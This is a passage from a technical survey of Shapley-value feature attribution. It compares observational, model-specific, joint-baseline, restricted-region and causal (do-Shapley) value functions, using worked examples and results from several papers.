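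Frye and colleagues answer that pasting is not a controlled study of how the model depends on its inputs, because the outputs at unrealistic inputs may be arbitrary. The argument they are answering justifies running the model on such inputs, but averaging the outputs is a poor way to report what happens there. Scores of 1.5 and −1 suggest that something is wrong but don't show at which input. An engineer would learn more from the comparisons with single background rows that Merrick and Taly recommend, because one of them would include the input (1, 0). A loan applicant has less reason to care, since no real application would produce that input.

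### Weighting the output by the data density

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, propose to reduce the influence of unrealistic inputs by multiplying each output by the density of the data. Their joint baseline function uses one reference input, x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest),

where p is the density, or the probability if the features are discrete. A variant averages this product over many reference inputs.

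It is the only function that satisfies their axioms, which apply the usual conditions to the model and the density together. For instance, v is linear in both, and a feature scores zero if neither depends on it. Another axiom, robustness, requires that if two models satisfy |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × p(x) ≤ ε at every input, their values of v differ by at most a constant times ε. With ε = 0.01, the models' outputs can differ by up to 1 where the density is 0.01, and by up to 10 where it is 0.001.

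However, the scores no longer divide up the prediction, because they add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′). In the example with two equal features, take (0, 0) as the reference input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have probability zero, so v is zero for every coalition except the full one, where it is 1 × 0.5. Each feature therefore scores 0.25 under all three models. The scores add up to 0.5, although the output is 1 higher for the case than for the reference input. A feature that the model ignores still gets half the credit.

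Taufiq and colleagues give a worse example. Two independent features have standard normal distributions, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels the x₁ terms and leaves a function proportional to exp(−x₂²/2). As a result, x₁, the only feature the model uses, gets a score of zero for every case, and x₂ gets all the credit.

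Yeh and colleagues prove that the observational function does not meet their robustness condition. This is consistent with the identical scores in the table of three models, because those models differ only at inputs that never occur, while the condition also allows large differences at rare inputs. If the case to explain is rare, its prediction can change a great deal, and scores that add up to the prediction must change with it. The joint baseline function avoids this by multiplying the prediction by a small density, so it is robust partly because it explains that product instead of the prediction.

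A robustness test on the census data used a network deliberately made to depend on sex. A second network agreed with it on more than 99 per cent of test cases but responded to sex in the opposite direction at unrealistic inputs. The average score for sex became negative under the single-baseline function and its averaged version. It fell by more than half under two estimates of the observational function, and only slightly under the joint baseline function. One of the two observational results is weak evidence about the function itself, because it came from altering the network that estimates v rather than the model.

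They estimated the density p by training a classifier to distinguish real inputs from masked ones and converting its output. This took 74 seconds for photographs from 50 classes, compared with 2,976 seconds for a network that estimates the observational function. They then removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images and measured how quickly two quantities fell, with lower numbers being better.

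| Function | Output × density | Output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Joint baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Single baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Observational | 0.348 | 0.556 |

As expected from the formula, the joint baseline scores were the best guide to the product but not to the model's output.

### Restricting the average to realistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues instead discard the unrealistic inputs. They choose a region Z that contains the realistic ones, including the case to explain, and define

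v(S) = E[f(X) ∣ do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

An analyst draws the dropped features as for the model-specific or causal function, removes every completed input that falls outside Z, and averages the remaining outputs. The same value is a ratio of two ordinary averages:

v(S) = E[f(X) × 1(X ∈ Z) ∣ do(X_S = x_S)] / P(X ∈ Z ∣ do(X_S = x_S)),

where 1(X ∈ Z) is 1 for inputs inside the region and 0 for the rest. The only addition to the usual calculation is a classifier that estimates whether an input belongs to Z. The region can contain all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, or it can be the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99.9 per cent.

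This function stays linear in the model, and its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output within Z. Changes to the model outside Z do not affect v, and changes of at most δ inside Z change v by at most δ. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that no other way of drawing inputs that has this kind of robustness comes closer to the distribution that the intervention produces.

Restricting inputs to the region Z removes the general guarantee that unused features score zero. If features are drawn in the model-specific way, the guarantee still holds when Z is a box, with a separate range for each feature. But the realistic combinations of height and arm span form a narrow ellipse, so knowing one value restricts the other. When two features are always equal, Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Setting x₂ = 1 then leaves (1, 1) as the only permitted input, and both features score 0.25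 even in the model that equals x₁. In this case, the restricted function is the same as the observational one. A larger Z brings the scores closer to the unrestricted ones but admits more unrealistic inputs.

One simulation used two features with a correlation of 0.85, where x₁ affects x₂, and a model that outputs x₁. An altered model gave the same output within a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data, but added 5x₂ outside it. The simulation explained 500 cases with each model. For the original model, the unrestricted causal function never gave x₂ the larger score, while the restricted function did so in 4 per cent of cases, the averaged joint baseline function in about 20 per cent and the observational function in more than 30 per cent. For the altered model, x₂ had the larger score in more than 50 per cent of cases under the unrestricted function and about 10 per cent under the restricted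 one, the lowest share for any of the functions. In theory the restricted scores should not change, so the rise from 4 to about 10 per cent probably reflects errors in estimating the region or the averages.

The authors also tested classifiers on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and on crime data for US communities. The classifiers used only race for realistic inputs and only two artificial columns for unrealistic ones. Under the model-specific function, an artificial column was the top feature more often than race. The same happened under the observational and averaged joint baseline functions, partly because the columns were correlated with race. Under the restricted function, race was the top feature in most cases and the artificial columns never were. The test favoured this function because the authors altered the classifiers outside the same region Z that they used for the explanations.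 They acknowledge that the function does not protect against changes inside Z, so the result depends on how well an analyst can estimate the region.

### Removing words and image patches

Text and image models raise the same problem, because removing a word or patch from an input always leaves something else in its place. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defines v(S) as the model's output when a mask token replaces every word or patch outside the coalition, which amounts to comparing the case with a single baseline. Even numbers written as text can end up with a bad replacement. *TabSHAP* (2026) notes that deleting one token from "Age: 50" can leave "Age: 0", and therefore masks whole features at a time.

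Researchers disagree about whether masking is safe. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating an unrealistic input. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, count mask tokens among the causes of distorted predictions. In their main example, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that vision transformers avoid this distortion if one discards the patches instead of blacking them out, which is not possible with older convolutional networks.

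Sridhar and colleagues measure the distortion by how much masking changes the share of inputs that the model assigns to each class. Some change is legitimate, because "healthy" may be the best guess when most of a tumour is hidden. To correct the distortion, they leave the model unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its class scores, so that its predictions for masked inputs match those for the complete inputs. With this adjustment, the highest-ranked patches of brain scans better preserved the model's confidence when shown alone. But this check also relies on masked inputs, and the attributions describe the adjusted model rather than the original.

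Another approach fills the gaps with plausible text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the chosen words unchanged and has a language model write the rest, which avoids fragments such as "movie bad". It uses the resulting texts in LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, and not in a Shapley calculation. On 150 texts, its scores matched the words people had marked as important better than standard LIME's scores did, but agreement with human readers does not show that the scores describe the classifier correctly. The replacement words are also not a neutral sample, because the language model is instructed to preserve the classifier's prediction in half of the texts and change it in the other half.

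## Intervening on features in a causal graph

The model-specific function leaves out the effects that features have on each other, even when unrealistic inputs are discarded. The causal function includes these effects, so setting a person's weight also changes the blood pressure that the model receives as input.

Heskes and colleagues agree with Janzing and colleagues that v(S) should describe an intervention. But they chose not to separate the real features from the program's inputs, because they want root causes, such as genetic markers, to get credit for their influence through other features.

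### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that the features in S are already set and feature i joins them. The model's input then changes in two ways. The entry for i, previously a random draw, becomes x_i. The remaining dropped features may also get a new distribution, because i may affect some of them. Heskes and colleagues separate the two changes by inserting a step in which only the entry for i has changed. If X_rest stands for the dropped features other than i, there are three averages to compare:

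A = E[f(x_S, X_i, X_rest) ∣ do(X_S = x_S)]

B = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) ∣ do(X_S = x_S)]

C = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) ∣ do(X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i)]

A is v(S) and C is v(S ∪ {i}), so the feature's contribution is C − A. This is the sum of a direct effect, B − A, which comes from the feature's own input to the model, and an indirect effect, C − B, which comes through the other features. Averaging each effect over all feature orders gives a direct and an indirect score, which add up to the feature's Shapley value.

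The model-specific function draws X_rest from the same distribution whether or not i is in the coalition, so B and C are equal and the indirect effect is zero in every order. An analyst can split an observational score the same way by conditioning on features instead of intervening on them. But the second part then measures the information x_i carries about the other features, including the causes of i, so it is not really an effect of i.

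B combines x_i with values of the other features that may never occur with it. The split can therefore depend on unrealistic inputs even when v(S) and v(S ∪ {i}) do not.

In a hypothetical example, a model adds 0.1 points of risk for each kilogram of weight and 0.2 points for each unit of blood pressure. Each extra kilogram raises blood pressure by 0.5 units on average, blood pressure does not affect weight, and the two have no common cause. A patient weighs 20 kilograms more than average and has a blood pressure 16 units above average, so the model's output for this patient is 2 + 3.2 = 5.2 points above its average.

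If weight joins first, it adds 2 points directly and another 2 by raising the expected blood pressure by 10 units. Blood pressure then adds 1.2 for the 6 units that weight doesn't explain. If blood pressure joins first, it adds 3.2 and leaves weight unchanged. Weight then adds 2 directly and has no indirect effect, because blood pressure is already fixed.

| Order | Weight, direct | Weight, indirect | Blood pressure, direct |
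|---|---|---|---|
| Weight first | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Blood pressure first | 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |

The causal scores are 3 for weight and 2.2 for blood pressure, while the model-specific scores are 2 and 3.2. Since the total is fixed, the point that weight gains from its indirect effect is subtracted from the score for blood pressure. The direct part of a causal score can therefore differ from the model-specific score. Blood pressure has only a direct effect here, but its causal score is one point lower than its model-specific score because half of the orders attribute 10 of its 16 units to weight.

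The supplement to the paper derives the general formula for a linear model with two features. Let b₁ and b₂ be the coefficients, d₁ and d₂ the distances of the two values from their means, and a the average change in the second feature for each unit of the first. If the first feature affects the second and they have no common cause, the causal scores are

φ₁ = b₁d₁ + ½ab₂d₁ and φ₂ = b₂d₂ − ½ab₂d₁.

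The observational function also shifts credit in the opposite direction, from weight to blood pressure, because high blood pressure is evidence of high weight. If each extra unit of blood pressure goes with 0.8 kilograms of extra weight, the observational scores are 2.36 for weight and 2.84 for blood pressure.

Even with this split, a single indirect score covers every path from a feature to the output. In *PWSHAP*, Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023) consider this too coarse for questions of fairness. In their example, a model predicts college admission from sex, exam results and department. Sex may affect admission fairly, if one sex applies more often to competitive departments, or unfairly, through an admissions officer's prejudice. They therefore calculate a separate effect for each path from the observational function and a causal graph that the user supplies. Their method covers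 only one chosen binary feature, such as a medical treatment.

### Four causal structures behind the same data

To show how much the causal graph matters, Heskes and colleagues use a model with two features that ignores the first, f = bx₂. Both features have a mean of zero, and the expected value of the second, given the first, is ax₁. Four causal structures could produce these data:

- x₁ affects x₂. For instance, x₁ is the season, x₂ is the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature.
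- x₂ affects x₁. Now x₂ is the season and x₁ the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season.
- A confounder affects both, as with obesity (x₁) and sleep apnea (x₂) in the earlier example.
- Each affects the other, as when obesity worsens apnea and apnea worsens obesity.

Because the model uses only x₂, every coalition containing x₂ has value bx₂ under all three functions, and the empty coalition has value zero. The functions can therefore differ only in v({1}), and the first feature's score is half of v({1}).

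Observing x₁ changes the expected value of x₂ to ax₁ in all four structures, so the observational v({1}) is always abx₁. The model-specific function leaves x₂ at its average of zero, so v({1}) is always zero. Under the causal function, v({1}) is abx₁ if setting x₁ changes x₂ and zero if it does not. (For mutual effects, the authors assume that the two features settle into an equilibrium in which setting one has the same consequences as observing it.)

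The table gives the score of x₁ followed by the score of x₂.

| Causal structure | Model-specific | Observational | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ affects x₂ | 0 and bx₂ | ½abx₁ and bx₂ − ½abx₁ | ½abx₁ and bx₂ − ½abx₁ |
| x₂ affects x₁ | 0 and bx₂ | ½abx₁ and bx₂ − ½abx₁ | 0 and bx₂ |
| A confounder affects both | 0 and bx₂ | ½abx₁ and bx₂ − ½abx₁ | 0 and bx₂ |
| Each affects the other | 0 and bx₂ | ½abx₁ and bx₂ − ½abx₁ | ½abx₁ and bx₂ − ½abx₁ |

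Any credit for x₁ is indirect, since the model does not read it, and all the credit for x₂ is direct.

The same data and model can thus have different causal explanations. The scores always have the same total, so one cannot detect a wrong graph by adding them up.

The observational function treats all four structures alike. In the hotel example, it assigns credit to temperature for a prediction based on the season, although changing the temperature would not change the season. Heskes and colleagues count this as an error, but it is one only if the score is supposed to measure an effect.

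In every row, the causal scores match one of the other two columns only because the model ignores x₁. In the weight and blood pressure example, the model uses both features, and all three functions give different scores.

### Bicycle rentals on two mild days

The choice between the columns matters most when the same feature value is normal in one context and unusual in another. Suppose a model predicts 150 more bicycle rentals for each extra degree and ignores the season. The average temperature is 15 degrees over the year, 5 in winter and 17 in autumn. For a day at 13 degrees, the model predicts 300 rentals below its yearly average in either season.

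| Day at 13 degrees | Model-specific: season | Model-specific: temperature | Causal: season | Causal: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | −300 | −750 | +450 |
| Autumn | 0 | −300 | +150 | −450 |

The model-specific explanation is the same for both days. Under the causal function, the temperature lowers the prediction in autumn and raises it in winter, because 13 degrees is warm for winter.

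Heskes and colleagues tested this contrast on real rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 80 per cent of the days. The seven features were the number of days since January 2011 (the long-term trend), the cosine and sine of the time of year, the temperature, the "feels like" temperature, wind speed and humidity. They assumed that the trend comes first in the causal order, then the season, then the four weather features. They also assumed that the two seasonal features share a common cause and that the weather features affect one another.

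On the test days, the model-specific function attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. The causal function attributed much more of the high summer rentals and low winter rentals to the season.

The paper then compares 10 October 2012, at 13 degrees, with 3 December 2012, at 13.27 degrees. (A chart in Bucur (2025), *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, slides by a co-author, dates the October day to the 9th.) The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day, which is relatively low for October, and 6,241 for the December day, which is relatively high for December. The model-specific scores for season and temperature were nearly the same on both days. Both features received credit in the causal scores, which differed between the days.

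The experiment shows that the difference between the two functions also appears with a complex model and real data. It cannot show that the causal scores are correct, because nobody knows the correct scores. It also relies on an assumed causal order and on two days picked to bring out the contrast.

The two-day comparison also leaves out the ordinary observational function, which takes the season into account too. In the invented example, the observational and causal functions give the same scores. Olsen's *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* repeats the set-up with the *shapr* software and includes all three functions. The mean squared difference between v(S) and the model's full prediction was about 1.10 million for the observational function, 1.15 million for the causal one and 1.40 million for the model-specific one. The comparison is rough because the runs used different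 numbers of coalitions, but it suggests that for these data the causal function is much closer to the observational one than to the model-specific one. The bicycle data therefore support accounting for dependence between features more strongly than they support intervening instead of observing.

When the features depend on each other only weakly, the choice between causal and model-specific scores makes little difference. The two were quite similar in the supplement's example, a small neural network that distinguishes healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. Its features include age, sex, education, several biological markers and the number of copies of the gene variant APOE4.

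### Admitting only orders with causes first

Another way to use causal knowledge is the restriction mentioned earlier, which admits only orders in which causes join before their effects. Frye, Rowat and Feige justify this restriction in *Asymmetric Shapley values* by objecting to the symmetry axiom, which gives two features equal credit if they carry the same information. If one causes the other, an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause.

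Their solution replaces the equal weights in the Shapley average with a weight w(π) for each order π:

φ_i = Σ_π w(π) × (v(features up to and including i in π) − v(features before i in π)).

The weights on the possible feature orders add up to 1. To favour root causes, an analyst gives zero weight to every order in which a feature comes before one of its known causes, and equal weight to the rest. The scores still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. Partial causal knowledge is enough to compute them. If the analyst knows only that age comes before education, the other features can still join in any order.

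A cause then joins while its effects are unknown, so it gets full credit for what it contributes through them, while an effect gets credit only for what its value adds once its causes are known. In the invented winter example, season would score −1,500 and temperature +1,200, compared with −750 and +450 when both orders count.

Frye and colleagues combined this restriction with the observational function, but it works with the causal one too. The next table shows the first feature's score in each of the four structures. The second feature always gets the rest of bx₂.

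| Causal structure | Observational, causes first | Causal, causes first |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ affects x₂ | abx₁ | abx₁ |
| x₂ affects x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| A confounder affects both | ½abx₁ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | ½abx₁ | ½abx₁ |

The restriction corrects the observational score when x₂ affects x₁, because x₁ can then join only after x₂ and adds nothing. It doesn't help when the features share a confounder and neither causes the other. Both orders still count, so obesity gets credit for a prediction it does not influence. Heskes and colleagues conclude that choosing the orders is separate from choosing between observing and intervening, and that restricting the orders is not a substitute for intervening.

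In the bicycle experiment, the restricted scores put most of the emphasis on the season, and the choice between the observational and the causal function made little difference. Olsen likewise found that restricting the observational scores often gave more credit to the trend and the season, while the scores for the two temperature features shrank. The restriction also reduces computation, because only 20 of the 128 coalitions fit the assumed causal order.

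Frye and colleagues tried their method on a neural network that predicts high incomes from census data, like the one described earlier. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as marital status, occupation and working hours. They used global scores, which divide the model's accuracy among the features. Sex had a fairly small observational score when all orders counted, but the largest score of any feature when its possible effects had to come after it. They attribute about 3 per cent of the accuracy to sex, which is substantial because the model is right 85 per cent of the time and always guessing the larger class would be right 76 per cent of the time.

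This result means that sex predicts income fairly well on its own, partly because it is associated with marital status, occupation and hours. The network need not rely heavily on the entry for sex. To read the score as an effect of sex, we would also have to assume that no hidden common cause produces these associations.

An auditor can also reverse the order to test for discrimination. Suppose that gender affects which department people apply to, some departments admit fewer applicants, and the auditor considers gender's influence through department choice fair. The auditor can require the department to join before gender, so that gender's score measures only what it adds once the department is known. A large score suggests that gender influences the model's output in some other way.

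### An arrow of zero strength

Restricting the orders makes the scores sensitive to arrows that have no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with an XOR model, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features equals 1, and 0 otherwise. The features are independent, and each equals 1 half of the time.

The average output is ½. Setting one feature leaves the expected output at ½, because the result still depends on the other feature. The feature set second is therefore credited with the whole difference between the actual output and the average. When the output is 1, that difference is ½, so averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of ¼.

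Suppose an analyst adds an arrow of strength zero from x₁ to x₂. The data, the model and every value of v stay the same, but x₁ must now join first, so it scores 0 and x₂ scores ½. An arrow in the other direction would reverse the scores.

The supplement varies the strength of the arrow with a parameter ε, where the two features are equal with probability (1 + ε)/2. When both features are 0, the output is 0 and the theoretical scores are as follows.

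| Strength ε | Causal, all orders: x₁ | Causal, all orders: x₂ | Causal, causes first: x₁ | Causal, causes first: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.40 |

The scores based on all orders change gradually with ε, while the restricted scores jump as soon as the arrow appears. The same jump occurred in simulations with 100 neural networks for each arrow strength, each trained on 100 data points.

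The jump occurs because the restricted scores are designed to measure what x₂ adds once x₁ is known. But we often can't use data to distinguish a very weak arrow from a missing one, and here the ranking of the features depends on that distinction. Heskes and colleagues therefore recommend the restriction only where causality follows from a clear order in time. Otherwise they prefer to keep all orders, because the scores are then less sensitive to mistakes in the graph.

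### Credit for an inherited value

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* objects to both versions. When causes must join first, a cause never gets credit for interacting with its effects. In the XOR model, for example, x₁ loses all credit for the interaction. When all orders count, an effect can join before its cause and get credit for the part of its value inherited from that cause.

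The paper illustrates the second objection with two features. The first, x₁, is a random number between 0 and 1. The second, x₂, is x₁ plus another independent random number between 0 and 1. The output is the larger of the two features, and the case to explain is (1, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0). Setting x₁ first raises the expected output to 3/2, and then setting x₂ adds 1/2. Setting x₂ first adds 2, and then setting x₁ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a score of 3/4 and x₂ a score of 5/4. The paper calls this misleading because half of x₂'s value came from x₁.

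Its alternative scores the arrows of the graph instead of the features. An analyst fixes the value that each arrow transmits, one arrow at a time, handling the arrows into a feature before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows, including the arrow to the model's output. In the example, x₁ gets 3/2 and x₂ gets 1/2.

These scores happen to match those the causal function gives when x₁ must join first. They also depend on the baseline. The 3/2 includes an average of ½ from the second feature's own random part, which the baseline of zero leaves out. With the average output of 1 as the baseline, each feature scores ½ under the arrow method, and the claim that x₁ should score higher than x₂ no longer holds.

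The method is also still sensitive to arrows of zero strength. In the XOR example, adding one leaves three permitted orders of the arrows. x₂'s arrow to the output gets the whole ½ in two of these orders, and x₁'s arrow gets it in the third. The scores therefore change from ¼ each to 1/6 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, a smaller change than before.

The objection about inherited credit has merit if the aim is to explain how this case got its feature values. An analyst who instead wants to know what would happen if someone set x₂ to 2 has good reason to credit x₂ with the full change, wherever its actual value came from.

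### The appeal to human explanation

Heskes and colleagues claim that causal scores fit well with how people explain things. They rely on norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to this theory, people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative, and what counts as normal depends on the context. A Shapley score is also based on a comparison, in which the reference distribution determines what is normal. The model-specific function compares 13 degrees in December with the average for the whole year, which few people would do.

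This is a reasonable argument for taking the context into account, but it doesn't single out the causal function, because the observational function also compares the December temperature with what is normal for the season. The two functions differ in the hotel and confounder examples, where the argument is that an explanation should not credit a feature that has no influence on the output. That matches the common view that explanations cite causes, which the paper also invokes. However, people accept some explanations that cite evidence, as when a doctor justifies a diagnosis by pointing to a symptom.

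Psychology does not settle which orders to use either. The paper links averaging over all orders to the idea, which it traces to the philosopher David Lewis, that people judge causes by imagining several possible scenarios. It also cites work by the psychologist Barbara Spellman suggesting that people give most of the credit or blame for a chain of events in time to the root cause, which favours orders with causes first. For the two mild days, the paper calls the scores based on all orders the more natural explanation, but offers no evidence from readers for that judgement.

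The paper calls for user studies to establish how far causal scores meet practitioners' needs, but reports none. Bucur's 2025 overview lists several extensions of the method and medical work on the spread of COVID-19, deaths among dialysis patients and cancer diagnosis, but no user study. The high rating that analysts gave to separate draws in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* gives some reason to doubt the claim. Researchers could test it directly by showing people the same prediction with observational, model-specific and causal scores, and checking which scores help them predict correctly what an intervention would do.

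## What the causal function needs in order to be computed

An analyst needs only the model and a sample of rows to compute the model-specific function. The causal function also requires knowledge of how the features affect each other, and the analyst can learn only part of this from data.

The formula for interventions given earlier has a factor for each dropped feature's probability given its parents. To use it, the analyst has to decide for every pair of features whether one directly affects the other, and in which direction. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, because it means that setting one feature would not directly change the other.

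The formula also assumes that no hidden common causes link the features. A hidden cause is not a problem if the analyst knows which features it affects and no arrow connects them, as with the genetic predisposition in the example of obesity and sleep apnea. It becomes a problem when an arrow connects two features that share the hidden cause.

Finally, the data must be sufficient to estimate how each feature depends on its parents, even for combinations that only an intervention would produce. In the bicycle example, setting the temperature to 30 degrees requires estimating the "feels like" temperature for winter days at 30 degrees. The data contain no such days, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

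### When the data and the graph do not fix an effect

The effect of an intervention is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed variables together determine it, so that any two causal models with the same graph and observed distribution give the same effect. Identifiability does not depend on sample size.

Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, give an example in which a hidden cause makes an effect unidentifiable. Here it is in medical terms. Doctors give sicker patients a higher dose of a drug, and nobody records how sick each patient was. The dose may affect later health, and severity may affect both. Severity U and the noise E are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the dose always equals U. Two models fit this graph:

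- Model A: health = dose − U + E
- Model B: health = E

In model A, the drug helps as much as the illness harms. Since the dose equals U, these effects cancel, and health equals E in every observed case. The two models therefore produce the same data, in which dose and health are unrelated. But if someone sets the dose to 2 for randomly chosen patients, whose average severity is 0, their average health is 2 under model A and 0 under model B.

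Suppose a prediction model takes dose and health as inputs and outputs the health value. For a patient with a dose of 2, the causal score of dose is half of v({dose}), which is 1 under model A and 0 under model B. No amount of data on dose and health alone can distinguish the two models. Recording severity as well would help only if equally ill patients sometimes received different doses.

### Ordered groups of features

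Few analysts can draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues require less information. The analyst puts features that are hard to order into the same group and arranges the groups from causes to effects. For each group of several features, the analyst also states whether their remaining dependence comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence.

An intervention then has a simple formula. P(X_rest ∣ do(X_S = x_S)) is a product with one factor per group:

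- for a group with a hidden common cause, P(dropped features in the group ∣ earlier groups);
- for a group with mutual influence, P(dropped features in the group ∣ earlier groups, coalition features in the group).

A group with a single feature needs no declaration. Sampling follows the causal order as before, but one group at a time.

For the bicycle data, Olsen shows the steps that the *shapr* package takes when the coalition contains only the cosine of the time of year. The package draws the trend from its overall distribution, then the sine given the trend, and then the four weather features given the trend, cosine and sine. It does not use the fixed cosine to draw the sine, because the analyst has declared that neither affects the other.

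This choice creates unrealistic inputs. The cosine and sine are two coordinates of the same date, so when the cosine is at its maximum, the sine must be zero. The sampler does not enforce this constraint, so many of its draws correspond to no day of the year. Treating the two coordinates as a single feature would avoid the problem.

In the paper by Heskes and colleagues, the formula draws the dropped features of a confounded group jointly, because the hidden cause still links features that nobody has set, but the pseudocode in the supplement draws them separately. As with the model-specific function, this difference can change v when the features interact in the model.

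Every factor in the formula is an ordinary conditional probability, so the estimators described earlier for the observational function also work here. The method achieves this by excluding two difficult cases: hidden causes that link different groups, and groups with both a hidden cause and mutual influence. In the drug example, every available declaration gives the dose a score of zero, which is wrong if model A is true.

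In *shapr*, the user enters the groups in the `causal_ordering` argument and the declarations in the `confounding` argument. An earlier package, written for the original paper, always assumed that features were normally distributed. *shapr* can compute the causal function with any of its sampling methods, but not with its regression methods, because those estimate v(S) from the model's outputs for observed cases, which yields the observational function.

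The extra sampling steps take time. With the Gaussian method, Olsen's causal run took 30 seconds to explain 144 predictions using all 128 coalitions. The observational run took 11 seconds but stopped after 70 coalitions, so the causal function needed roughly 40 per cent more time per coalition.

### Estimating effects on a real outcome

Do-Shapley values divide up a real outcome Y instead of a model's output. For example, a video streaming company might want to know how much sales calls, discounts and software bugs each contribute to keeping a customer. The company has no function that returns Y for any given input, so it must estimate from data how the features affect both the outcome and each other.

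Checking identifiability coalition by coalition would take 2ⁿ tests for n features. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* that all the effects are identifiable if no feature is connected to anything it directly affects, including Y, by a path made up only of hidden common causes. Checking this condition takes on the order of n³ steps. The drug example doesn't meet it, because severity is a hidden common cause of dose and health.

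If there are no hidden common causes at all, the value of a coalition is

E[Y ∣ do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ E[Y ∣ x_S, x_rest] × product over each dropped feature j of P(x_j ∣ features before j),

where the sum runs over all values of the dropped features. A second special case allows hidden causes among the features, but no arrows between them and no hidden causes shared with Y. The product then becomes P(x_rest), and the formula is the model-specific function with a regression for Y in place of f.

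In this second case, the three estimators that Jung and colleagues propose are easy to describe. The regression estimator fits a model m that predicts Y, writes the coalition's values into every row and averages the predictions. Inverse probability weighting uses the real outcomes of the cases that already have the coalition's values. It weights each of them by 1 divided by the probability of those values given the case's other features, so that the weighted cases resemble the whole population. Double machine learning combines the two by averaging

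m(x_S, x_rest^k) + w_k × (Y_k − m(x^k))

over all cases k, where x^k contains the case's own feature values. The weight w_k is zero unless the case has the coalition's values. If the regression is right, its errors average out to zero. If the weights are right, the second term corrects the regression's bias. The combined estimator therefore converges to the true value as long as one of its two parts does. All three estimators fit their components on one half of the data, evaluate them on the other half, and then swap the halves. They average the results over random orders of the features.

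The researchers tested the estimators on simulated data with three features and between 100 and 1,000 cases. All three estimators did about equally well when the components were accurate. When noise made the components less accurate, the combined estimator had the smallest errors. It also converged when either the regression or the weights were deliberately wrong.

They then compared feature rankings with the true do-Shapley ranking. Across three causal graphs, the combined estimator's ranking correlated with the true one at 0.8 to 1.0, while the observational ranking correlated with it at −0.74 to 0.52. Observational scores measure something else, so they can give the wrong ranking for a causal question even when they are estimated well. The estimators were given the correct graph in every simulation. They also assume discrete features, and the researchers knew of no general estimator for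 all the graphs that pass their test.

### Learned causal models and exact scores

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* uses one trained causal model instead of deriving a separate formula for each coalition. The model follows the assumed graph and has a learned equation for each variable given its parents. To simulate an intervention, the analyst replaces the equations of the coalition's features with fixed values and runs the remaining equations.

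If an effect is identifiable, any such model that reproduces the observed distribution gives the right answer. If it is not, the model still returns a number, with no warning that another model that fits equally well would return a different one. The analyst must therefore check identifiability separately. According to Witter and colleagues, earlier practice was to check each coalition as it came up, so a failure could waste hours of computation. They prove that if the effect of each single feature on Y is identifiable, the effect of every coalition is too, so it is enough to check the features one at a time.

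The graph can also reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate. If smoking affects shortness of breath only through cancer, smoking makes no difference once cancer is fixed, so the coalition of cancer alone has the same value as the coalition of cancer and smoking. The 2025 method stores such values and reuses them. Witter and colleagues find all the groups of equivalent coalitions directly.

Each group has a smallest and a largest coalition. The smallest contains only features with a path to the outcome that no other member blocks. The largest adds every feature whose paths to the outcome are all blocked by those features. Every coalition between the two has the same value, so the Shapley formula becomes a sum over groups. Each group's weight depends only on the sizes of its smallest and largest coalitions and on whether they contain the feature whose Shapley value is being computed.

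To find the groups, the algorithm starts with the coalition of all features. Removing any member with an unblocked path to the outcome gives the largest coalition of another group. Repeating this step finds every group, using one graph search per group. The total time is of order r(n + e + T), where r is the number of groups, e the number of arrows, and T the time needed to compute one value of v.

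In a chain of ten features that ends in the outcome, only the coalition member nearest the outcome matters, so the 1,024 coalitions form 11 groups. But if every feature directly affects the outcome, no feature blocks another's effect, and grouping doesn't reduce the computation. This limits the method's use for explaining a model's output, because each feature the model uses has its own arrow to the output. Grouping helps most when a real outcome has few direct causes or a model uses few of the features. For 156 real data sets with graphs learned from the data, the number of groups, r, was often well below the number of coalitions, 2ⁿ.

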